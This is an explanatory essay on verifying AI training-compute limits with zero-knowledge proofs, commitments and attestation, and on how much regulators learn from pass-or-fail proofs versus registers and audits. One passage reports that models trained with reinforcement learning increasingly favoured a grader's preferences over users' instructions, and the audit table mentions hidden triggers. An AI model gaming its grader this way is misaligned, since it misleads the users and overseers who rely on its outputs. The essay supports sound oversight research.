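# Fixed rules versus regulatory discovery in minimal-disclosure oversight of AI

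## What a pass-or-fail proof tells a regulator

Minimal-disclosure oversight lets a regulator check that an AI developer followed a rule without seeing the rest of the developer's work. The developer (the prover) uses cryptography or special hardware to convince the regulator (the verifier) that one stated fact about a training run is true, such as that the run used less than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator receives only the result, and the data, code and finished model stay private. The drawback is that someone has to choose the fact beforehand.

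### Why regulators count compute

Training a large AI model means running simple arithmetic on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a run is its training compute. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

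Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons why lawmakers based their rules on compute rather than on training data or algorithms. Large runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. Operations can be added up, so a statute can set a numerical limit. Developers also have to set chips aside long before a big run starts, so they can tell early that they will cross the limit. The passage on notification in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* makes this last point about the EU's rules.

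Training compute does not measure danger. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and EU lawmakers wanted benchmarks used alongside it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model does not belong with the most capable ones, and the Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users or level of autonomy.

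California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure in nearly the same words. Its amended State Senate text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, so as of October 2026 the act's duties do not yet bind anyone.

All of these thresholds depend on the developer's own calculations. An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider may base its estimate on the number of chips and how long they run, or on the model's design. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* gives the allowed error margin as 30 percent. The provider also writes the technical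 documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, which covers the training process, data, compute and energy use.

The American states receive less, since neither California nor New York includes a compute figure among the disclosures in its statute, though New York's new office can ask for more. Each developer decides for itself whether it is a "frontier developer", and one that decides it is not has nothing to file. Ansari found that the EU, the former US federal rules and Britain's voluntary scheme also relied on self-reported figures, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking them. California's legislators saw the problem and required the state's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

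### Predicates, commitments and proofs

A proof would let the regulator check the claim itself, but the claim must be expressed as a predicate, which is a test, fixed in advance, that a run either passes or fails. "This run used fewer than 10^25 operations" is a predicate, but "This model is safe" is not, because nobody has written down a computation that would determine whether a model is safe.

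A predicate also has to specify which computation counts towards the total. The EU includes pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). The California and New York definitions list the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", with no mention of synthetic data. The same run can therefore have two different totals, and a proof covers only the one its predicate describes.

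Before proving anything, the developer publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the data in question. This works roughly like leaving a sealed envelope with the regulator. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving the training of a common type of prediction model, explains that the prover cannot later switch to a different value and the verifier cannot see the value.

The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A game shows how this can work. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of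 guessing right twenty times in a row would be under one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers ask for three properties, and the game has all of them:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts. Anna, who can see the colours, always answers correctly.
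- Soundness: a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. In the stronger version that *ZKBoost* uses, anyone who produces a valid proof must actually "know" the dataset and the model that make the statement true.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if it departs from the protocol to try to extract more.

Many schemes are also succinct, meaning that the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation behind it. A regulator without a data centre needs this because, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out, it lets people check a result without matching the prover's budget for chips.

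With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier has to trust that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice and that programmers implemented the check correctly. It does not have to trust the developer or the developer's machines to have carried out the proof honestly. Producing the proof takes the prover extra computation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), an early experiment, reported an overhead of about 4,000 times even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics.

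Attestation takes less computation than a proof and requires a different kind of trust. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which program it ran. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with that key, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. Such programs often run in a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

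Here the verifier has to believe that the maker kept its keys safe, that the design has no flaw or back door, and that nobody has tampered with the chip since. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of these security features are already common, but it also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on them. That reliance may be tolerable between a regulator and a company in the same country, but it is much harder to accept between rival states when one of them is home to the chip maker.

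### A run in three stages

A developer might spend 4 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, for a total of 9 × 10^24, a tenth below the EU threshold. The developer is willing to prove that it is below the threshold but wants to hide the figures for the three stages, because competitors could learn something from the split about how it trains.

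A textbook tool, the Pedersen commitment, is enough for this. It uses two public elements, g and h, of a mathematical group in which nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. To commit to a stage of x operations, the developer picks a random number r and publishes C = g^x · h^r. The random part hides x. Anyone can then multiply the three published commitments together:

C1 · C2 · C3 = g^(x1 + x2 + x3) · h^(r1 + r2 + r3)

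The result is a commitment to the total, and the regulator can compute this commitment without knowing the total or any of its parts. The developer then provides a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies in a stated interval, here from 0 to 10^25 − 1. It must also prove that no single stage is negative. Otherwise it could commit to an extra "stage" of minus 5 × 10^24 and bring an illegal total below the threshold.

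The regulator runs the check and gets a pass. It now knows that the developer fixed three numbers, that none of them is negative, that they add up to less than 10^25, and that the developer cannot quietly change them afterwards. (Even the number of stages is a small leak, which the developer could plug by adding stages of zero.) The list of what the regulator does not know is longer:

- How big the total is. A run of 9 × 10^24 and a run of 9 × 10^20 give the same pass. If ten developers all stopped just short of the line, the regulator would see ten passes and no pattern.
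- How the compute divides among the stages. The pass would look the same if fine-tuning had taken almost everything.
- Whether the numbers are true. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) the prover certifies a claim "relative to a committed training dataset", and the claim here is likewise relative to three committed numbers. They need not be lies to be wrong. If the true total were 30 percent above the developer's estimate, it would be 1.17 × 10^25, over the line, and the proof would still go through.
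- Whether there was a fourth stage, or a second run, that the developer never committed to.
- What the model learned from, what it can do, and how much compute people will spend on running it.

Engineering can narrow some of these gaps. A step-by-step proof of the training itself would base the count on the computation rather than on the developer's claim. Chips could also do the counting. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers added them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software. Finding undeclared runs is a separate task, for which Baker and colleagues look to methods such as power measurements, inspections and whistleblower programmes. The Commission's research centre also treats this task as unsolved. Its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose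 AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify declared and undeclared runs alike.

A better proof of the same predicate would not resolve the last item on the list. Baker and colleagues note that even a regulator that can firmly verify that a model took fewer than X operations still needs a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the worry behind it. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length each time somebody uses it. These figures are not measured, but if anything like them holds, the second model has the same capability and passes the test by a wide margin.

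### Learning what nobody asked

Regulatory discovery happens when a regulator learns something relevant that it had not known to ask about. Suppose the regulator in the example could see how much compute each stage used, and that the same developer had used 1 percent of its previous model's compute for fine-tuning. The new model's share is 2 parts in 9, or 22 percent. That breaks no rule and may mean nothing, but it would give an official a reason to contact the developer, which a pass alone would not.

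Regulators can add predicates over time. Policharla describes a system in which regulators specify the questions they want answered and developers prove the answers, so a regulator could add the predicate "fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the total" to next year's list. But the regulator would have to think of it first, and in the example it did so because it had seen the figures.

There are three main views on what to do about this. The first is that developers should prove only that they followed the rule, because a regulator cannot leak or misuse what it never receives. The second is that regulators must be able to look beyond the rule, because the most important dangers may be ones that no rule yet describes. The third is that developers should seal a full record of each run under commitments and open it in stages, when an agreed event or measurement entitles the regulator to see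 more. The ZkAudit scheme in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) already has part of this design, since the developer commits to its data and model first and auditors choose their questions later.

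## The case for proving the rule and revealing nothing else

Supporters of the first view argue that once lawmakers set a limit, the state needs to know only whether each developer kept to it. A developer that proves it did has given the state everything the rule calls for. What it did below the limit is its own business, much as a driver who passes a breath test doesn't have to tell the police where she spent the evening.

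This case rests on the claim that a regulator's right to information comes from the duty it enforces and goes no further. If lawmakers want to know more, they can write another rule in public and defend it. An official who may ask for anything that looks interesting can in effect invent duties. *ZKAP*, a proposal by the lawyer Radoslavov on a European Commission discussion forum, finds some support for this in EU law. It argues that inspecting a model's internals can conflict with trade secret protection and with the rule that organisations should process no more personal data than they need. The proposal is his own and not Commission policy.

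Current law gives regulators more information than this view would allow, including a developer's technical documentation in the EU. But the usual meaning of an audit supports the view. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes auditing as comparing conduct with a baseline set beforehand, such as a technical specification or a legal requirement. In its framework, a proof is evidence that establishes a fact about a computation, and a human auditor then decides what that fact means in law.

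Supporters also prefer proofs to self-reports and inspections. A self-report requires the regulator to trust the developer's arithmetic, and an inspection shows officials a great deal that has nothing to do with the rule. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts checking programs with nuclear inspectors, who notice whatever is around them and can recall it later. Both sides can read a checking program in full before it runs, and its programmers can write it to keep and send only the agreed result. This advantage is only as large as the risk that officials leak or misuse what they see, but it could matter a great deal between the United States and China, neither of which would let the other's inspectors roam through its data centres.

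A narrow request is also harder to refuse. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a check reveals nothing a company may legitimately withhold, the company has no honest reason to refuse it. One of its examples is a method for checking nuclear warheads before they are dismantled, which Princeton researchers demonstrated in 2014. An inspector passes neutrons through a warhead already known to be genuine and through the one due for destruction, and learns whether they match without learning how either is built.

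The essay's conclusion follows only where the check exists and works. The essay limits zero-knowledge proofs, for now, to confidential data that is small in volume, readable by an algorithm and already known to be authentic. A commenter objected that its opening examples, such as a cloud provider proving that it did not train on customers' data, involve far too much data to prove in practice. A frontier training run has the same problem. Nobody can yet supply such a proof, so a developer has good reason to decline to prove its compute use today.

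### A protocol for a whole training run

The most ambitious plan for proving compliance while revealing nothing else comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). They estimate what this would require for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta trained it on 16,384 chips, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

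Training consists of many steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of data, backpropagation works backwards through its layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters. Proving every multiplication across, say, 100,000 steps would take far too much computing power. In the protocol, the developer instead commits to the whole computation as it runs and proves parts that the regulator picks at random.

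The developer writes a private, machine-readable specification of one complete training step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the number format and rounding, the order in which chips combine their partial results, and how the developer draws each batch from the data. The regulator sees only the specification's hash, a short digital fingerprint of the kind used for commitments.

**The commitments before training.** The dataset and the starting parameters are too big for a single hash to be useful, so the developer builds a Merkle tree for each. It splits the data into pieces, hashes each piece, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the root. To show later that one piece out of a billion belongs under that root, the developer needs to supply only about 30 other hashes. It then publishes a single commitment:

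h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting parameters) ‖ H(declared limits) )

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end. The declared limits are public and include the maximum total FLOP.

So far the developer has only declared what it intends to do. To tie the declaration to real hardware, the regulator picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them, starting from the committed parameters, and proves that the step followed the specification. Because the regulator chooses the items after the commitment, the developer cannot prepare its answer in advance.

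At every training step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer. The developer adds these roots to a public chain in which each link includes the hash of the one before, so the developer cannot alter an early link without changing all the later ones.

The developer still produces all of this itself and could make up a consistent record of a computation that never took place, so the protocol needs network observations. Machines that train one model together exchange data constantly, and the regulator installs a tap on the cables between them to fingerprint the traffic. The proof must show that the values in the developer's record match that traffic. A cheaper variant uses a programmable network card that signs what it observed. This is a form of attestation, so the regulator has to trust the card's maker.

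The match works only if the same inputs produce bit-for-bit identical traffic, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest at the time. The developer has to force a fixed order, which adds more overhead than any other part of the scheme.

Before training begins, the regulator commits to a secret random seed that determines which steps, layers and array entries it will check. It reveals the seed only after the developer's record is complete and the regulator has signed the end of the chain, because a developer that knew the seed earlier could cheat in the parts that would not be checked.

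For each chosen step, the developer loads the stored parameters, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly on inputs it keeps hidden. The checker first confirms that every supplied value belongs under a published root, then recomputes the chosen entries and compares them. The repeated training step is most of the work, but it happens outside the proof and adds nothing to its size. The regulator receives about 200 kilobytes of proof and can check it on a laptop.

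### Why 4,605 samples are enough, and for what

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large matrices. For exact whole numbers, a checker can use an old shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and tests whether they agree. With rounded arithmetic, the two sides round differently, so the shortcut rejects correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries.

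Suppose a fraction f of the entries in a matrix is wrong. One random pick misses the errors with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The aim is to push this below 10^−20 when f is 1 percent:

k ≥ ln(10^20) / −ln(1 − f) ≈ 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605

The approximation uses the fact that −ln(1 − f) is close to f when f is small. The exact miss probability for 4,605 picks is 0.99^4605, or about 8 × 10^−21, so the check detects the deviation with probability slightly above 1 − 10^−20. This probability does not depend on the size of the matrix. One typical matrix in the Llama example has 33.5 million entries, and 4,605 picks are as likely to detect the deviation there as in a matrix with a hundred thousand entries. For a full training step, sampling cuts the work of proving by a factor of about 82,000.

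The figure applies to one matrix with errors in at least 1 percent of its entries. If 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, the same 4,605 picks miss all the errors about one time in a hundred, and at 0.01 percent they miss them 63 percent of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 10^−20 when 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong takes 46,052 picks.

The regulator also samples steps, and the odds of detection there are much weaker. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the regulator checks 1,000 of them, it misses all the false ones with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^−5 (one in 23,000). A single false step in a run of 100,000 would escape the same check 99 times in 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and describe the scheme as "detection-grade". That is probably good enough for a limit on compute, because a developer cannot hide much compute in a few steps. It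 is less reassuring for a rule that bans certain data, since a few steps may be all the developer needs.

### The running counter

The FLOP limit works through a counter that every step proof carries:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + (FLOP for step t, calculated from the specification), with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

If the next step would take the total over the maximum, the developer cannot produce a valid proof for that step. This improves on the three committed stage totals in the earlier example, which the developer could report honestly and still get wrong. Here the total follows from the computation described in the specification, and the challenges test whether the chips carried out that computation.

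However, the counter and the number of steps are public, so the regulator would learn roughly how big the run was as well as that it passed. The protocol as written therefore reveals more than minimal disclosure strictly allows. A range proof like the one in the earlier example could probably hide the total.

A developer that wants to exceed its declared compute has a few options, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a check for each:

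- It could train a bigger model than it declared. The Merkle tree of the parameters would then have the wrong shape, or the layers would not connect up, and one challenge would expose it.
- It could run more steps. The tap counts the rounds of communication, so the regulator compares two whole numbers.
- It could train on more data than it committed to, say α times as much. Each random check of a step's input then misses the extra data with probability 1/α, and Q checks all miss with probability α^−Q. For double the data, seven checks give a 99 percent chance of detection. For 10 percent more data, the regulator needs 49.

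Checking the compute limit alone would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a training run that costs $100 million. That budget pays for around ten input checks. Ten checks would almost certainly catch a developer that doubled its data, but a developer that added a tenth would go undetected 39 percent of the time. Developers just over the threshold are the most likely to try this, so a regulator would want to pay for more checks.

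### What it would cost

For a $100 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2 to 10 percent. Most of the increase, 1.6 to 8.2 percentage points, would come from forcing the chips to add in a fixed order. They measured this part, but only on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips, where it grew with the length of the text the model processed at once. Computing the Merkle roots would add another 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points if engineers can write faster software for it. Storing the parameters of the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is small for a data centre of this kind, and they estimate that the proofs would add about a third of a percentage point.

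They compare these numbers with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times the compute used for the training itself. The new figure is roughly five orders of magnitude lower, mostly because it covers only spot checks, while the earlier estimate is for systems that prove a computation in full.

Some of the low cost estimates also depend on choices that weaken the assurance. The budget of a third of 1 percent covers 10,000 small challenges, 600 that cover one layer or a few, and only ten proofs of a full step. But the one-in-23,000 figure assumes that the regulator samples 1,000 steps. A full-step proof costs about $14,000, so 1,000 of them would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget. The storage estimate has a similar limitation. To challenge any step after training, the regulator needs the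 developer to have kept the parameters from all 100,000 steps, which take up 81 petabytes, or to be able to recreate them exactly from occasional checkpoints.

The estimate for a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months, which would mean the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated work on 13 open problems.

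### What exists in late 2026

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reviewed what zero-knowledge systems for AI can do and ran several of them. The most advanced training results are for low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a large model and training only a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. At least one system can combine the proofs of many steps into a single certificate for a whole run.

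The table compares these results with the step proof that the June 2026 protocol needs. The systems differ in hardware, security level and length of text, so the times give only a rough sense of scale.

| What the proof covers | Scale | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a finished model | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
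| One training step of VGG-11, an older image network | Far smaller than a language model | About 15 minutes | *zkLLMPoT* |
| A finished model's score on text the regulator chose (main operations only) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| One full pre-training step | 405 billion parameters | 7 hours on 1,024 chips (an estimate, not a demonstration) | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

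Memory is a problem too. When Xia and colleagues tried to prove a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model on text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), the proof needed 45 gigabytes. It did not fit on a 40-gigabyte chip, but an 80-gigabyte chip finished it in 327 seconds.

The biggest gap is backpropagation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it at a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is too strong, because they also cite a system that proves the training of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. But such systems first convert the model's numbers into whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The missing piece is a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in the chips' own rounded arithmetic. The protocol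 needs this proof at 400,000 times the million-parameter target. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the proof the riskiest item on their list and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it turns out to be impossible.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also admit that their protocol covers only dense pre-training, where every part of the model works on every piece of text. Many of the largest models are sparse mixtures of experts, in which a small router network sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, so nobody can write down the exact computation in advance. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, is also out of scope, because the training data does not exist until the model generates it. They think they can extend the protocol to both, and acknowledge that both are increasingly important for the most capable models.

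This leaves a legal gap as well as a technical one, because the statutes also count compute used outside pre-training. In the earlier example, the developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training out of a total of 9 × 10^24. Even if the protocol worked perfectly, it would prove only the pre-training figure and leave the other 5 × 10^24 unverified, which is more than half the total that the EU counts.

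The method for observing the network is unfinished as well. The taps have to fingerprint more than 400 gigabits a second, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say an open, verifiable device that can do so still has to be built. Nobody has a stable way to translate raw traffic back into the arrays the developer committed to. The taps can't capture data that passes between chips inside the same machine, and the basic design assumes that the developer has not tampered with them. Xia and colleagues found no published design that commits to a model's arrays as they cross the network.

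A run of this size would also have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which looks the same as a small act of cheating. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse.

Other researchers working on verification treat training proofs as a later option. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes real-time proofs of a frontier model's outputs as increasingly plausible in the coming years, but mentions proofs of training compute only as an extension that two research groups discussed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on network taps and random sampling. It proposes examining the evidence on a computer with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as the "tentative plan B". Manifund's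 *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* requests funding for one researcher's salary and expenses to design the missing protocols.

Holders who don't want to wait until 2029 can use secure enclaves. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. He believes regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because chip makers did not design the current technology to withstand an attack by a major power.

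### Rules about method and data

Critics call minimal disclosure rigid because a FLOP count leaves out so much. Supporters reply that a FLOP count is only one predicate and that regulators can write others.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two further kinds of predicate. A predicate about method could state that the run contained no reinforcement learning, which the checker can confirm from the private specification. A predicate about data could state that a public classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) flags less than a certain share of the training set as, for example, material about dangerous pathogens. The regulator picks committed documents at random, and the developer proves how the classifier scored them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the flagged share in a sample of n documents falls more than ε below the true share with probability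 at most e^(−2nε²). If 1 percent of 10,000 sampled documents are flagged, the regulator can conclude that the true share is under 3 percent, with at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of error.

Predicates can cover the finished model too. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the model's parameters, the auditor then picks the test material, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the parameters. The score can measure how well the model predicts text, whether it performs equally well for two groups of people, or how it responds to prompts it should refuse. The developer doesn't have to prove how the model was trained, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The regulator has to fix its scoring method in advance but can choose its questions later.

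Together, these options answer much of the charge. A regulator could require proofs about compute, training method, data and behaviour without seeing any of the developer's code. It might even be able to require a new proof against an old commitment, if the developer has kept the data. Radoslavov limits the approach to duties that can be expressed in numbers, and leaves reasonableness and proportionality to human judgement. He also says that his system has no working prototype.

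The extra predicates are harder to enforce than a FLOP limit. Excess compute leaves traces in the shape of the model and the volume of traffic, but a document the classifier fails to recognise leaves none. For rules about data, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need close to 500 challenges, which could cost around $7 million if each covered a full step. The classifier is also public, so a developer could run its data through it beforehand and reword whatever it flags. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its cars to behave differently during tests. Harack also worries about developers who know the test, and suggests that the regulator keep its tests secret and run them where neither side can see the other's material. This could work with secure enclaves, but it doesn't fit a protocol in which the checking program is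 public.

The protocol would also reveal some new methods by accident. Its checker rejects any operation outside the specification's fixed vocabulary, so a developer that invented a new kind of operation could not get a proof until somebody extended the checker. The regulator would learn that something had changed without having known to ask. But much of the progress in AI comes from new arrangements of old operations, and a new training method built from the same matrix multiplications as earlier ones would pass.

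## The case for letting regulators look beyond the rule

Supporters of regulatory discovery argue that lawmakers need information about existing models to write rules. To choose a threshold such as 10^25 operations, lawmakers had to know roughly how much compute existing models had used and what those models could do. A proof that last year's training runs stayed under the threshold gives them none of the facts they need to choose the next one, or to decide whether compute is the right thing to limit.

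Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* why governments have few such facts. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. Inventors who want a patent must publish how their invention works. Regulators can't learn about the most advanced AI models in either way, because companies protect them with trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies choose to disclose, even on questions such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

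### How much a pass can carry

If a regulator has n predicates and each returns a pass or a fail, there are 2^n possible sets of results, so the results can carry at most n bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The regulator would usually learn much less than this, because most developers obey the law most of the time. If it expects a pass with probability p, the average information in one result is

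H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The result of a pass/fail predicate that a run passes with probability p carries an average of 1 bit of information when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Ten independent predicates with p at 0.99 would yield about 0.8 bits in total. Every compliant run passes all n predicates, so the results can't distinguish one compliant run from another, however large n is.

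Three invented runs show what this hides. The rule is that a run must use fewer than 10^26 operations, counted as California counts them.

| Run | Total FLOP | How the developer used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning | Pass |
| B | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 on pre-training, 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning | Pass |
| C | 2 × 10^24 | All of it on a small model that learned from a larger model's outputs | Pass |

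Run A is ordinary, but an official who saw the figures for run B would probably want to ask about it, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to please its grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

Run C would worry the official for another reason. Say the larger model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the limit. None of those operations count towards the small model's total. If the small model has picked up much of the larger one's ability, its own compute is a poor guide to what it can do.

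A regulator can still learn a lot within the limit of n bits. Two more predicates would separate the three runs: "reinforcement learning used more than half the compute" and "another model wrote most of the training data". Run A fits neither description, run B fits the first and run C fits the second. A regulator could also estimate a run's total compute this way. There are about 20 doublings between 10^20 and 10^26, so five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible sets of answers, would be enough to place the total within a factor of two.

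So a few bits can be enough for a regulator that knows what to ask. But if a fourth run were odd in a way nobody had asked about, the regulator couldn't tell it from run A.

A regulator can't see how the industry is changing by combining these results from several firms. If ten developers each trained one model a year, and the typical share of compute going to reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 60 percent over three years, the industry would have changed how it builds models. The regulator would have only thirty passes, with no figures to average or plot.

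Cryptographic commitments offer a partial remedy. Each firm could commit to its reinforcement learning compute, the regulator could multiply the ten commitments, and the firms could jointly open only the total. The regulator would see the total rise each year without learning any one firm's figure. It would learn more than it would from a pass result, but it would still have to choose the quantity in advance.

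### Registration and the case against secrecy

Hadfield's remedy is a register, which she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before deploying one of the most advanced models in a country, a developer would have to file:

- the compute and the quantity of data it used in training, and the number of parameters
- the nature and sources of the data
- the tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety
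- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

It would not have to meet any standard. The file would go to the government in confidence, much as tax returns do, and officials with every developer's file would have "a landscape view of technological development".

The last item on the list is open-ended, so a developer could use it to report a danger that no official had heard of. But the developer writes the answer, and although Hadfield would penalise incomplete or fraudulent filings, that doesn't help with dangers the developer has missed.

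The register would also miss much of what was unusual in the three runs. It records total compute but not how it was split between stages, so run B could look ordinary. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested an initial threshold just beyond GPT-4, the largest model at the time, to mark the limit of officials' knowledge. Run C's small model would probably fall below that threshold and never appear in the register.

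*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) questions whether secrecy should be the default. Computer security went through the same argument. Engineers used to protect systems by hiding how they worked, but the field slowly gave this up because attackers could still find hidden flaws, while people who might have reported them never saw them. As early as 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Security researchers now usually tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it.

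Companies often argue that openness would destroy their trade secrets. Hall and colleagues answer that software companies said the same for decades, and that growing openness does not appear to have crippled their industry.

Only part of this argument applies to a regulator. Hall and colleagues rely on a large community examining a system, while a government office might assign a handful of people. Hall and colleagues also don't ask developers to disclose every detail, and they accept that training data raises privacy problems that security researchers mostly didn't face. Supporters of minimal disclosure can accept some of what Kerckhoffs wrote. In the June 2026 protocol, for example, anyone can read the checking program, although the specification of the training step stays private.

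The argument about "negative guarantees" is harder for supporters of fixed rules to answer. A careful security engineer states which attacks a system does not protect against, as well as those it does. A regulator that accepts a pass on a compute rule could likewise publish a list of what the pass leaves open, but it could list only the gaps it knew about.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

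A register relies on what the developer reports about itself. Auditors could instead examine the model and the company directly, but what they find depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Send the model inputs and read what comes back | Failures that the auditor's own questions bring out |
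| Model internals ("white-box") | Inspect the parameters and the activity inside the network, use them to design attacks, and train the model further | Rare failures, hidden triggers, and abilities that safety training suppressed without removing |
| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read code, methods, training data and internal test results, and get help from the developer's engineers | Shortcuts in development, harmful training data, and gaps in the developer's own tests |

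Testing outputs has a milder form of the problem with predicates, because the auditor sees only responses to inputs that somebody thought of. Still, the auditor gets whole texts back and may notice something unexpected in them. Casper and colleagues point out that such tests can find failures but can't show that there are none.

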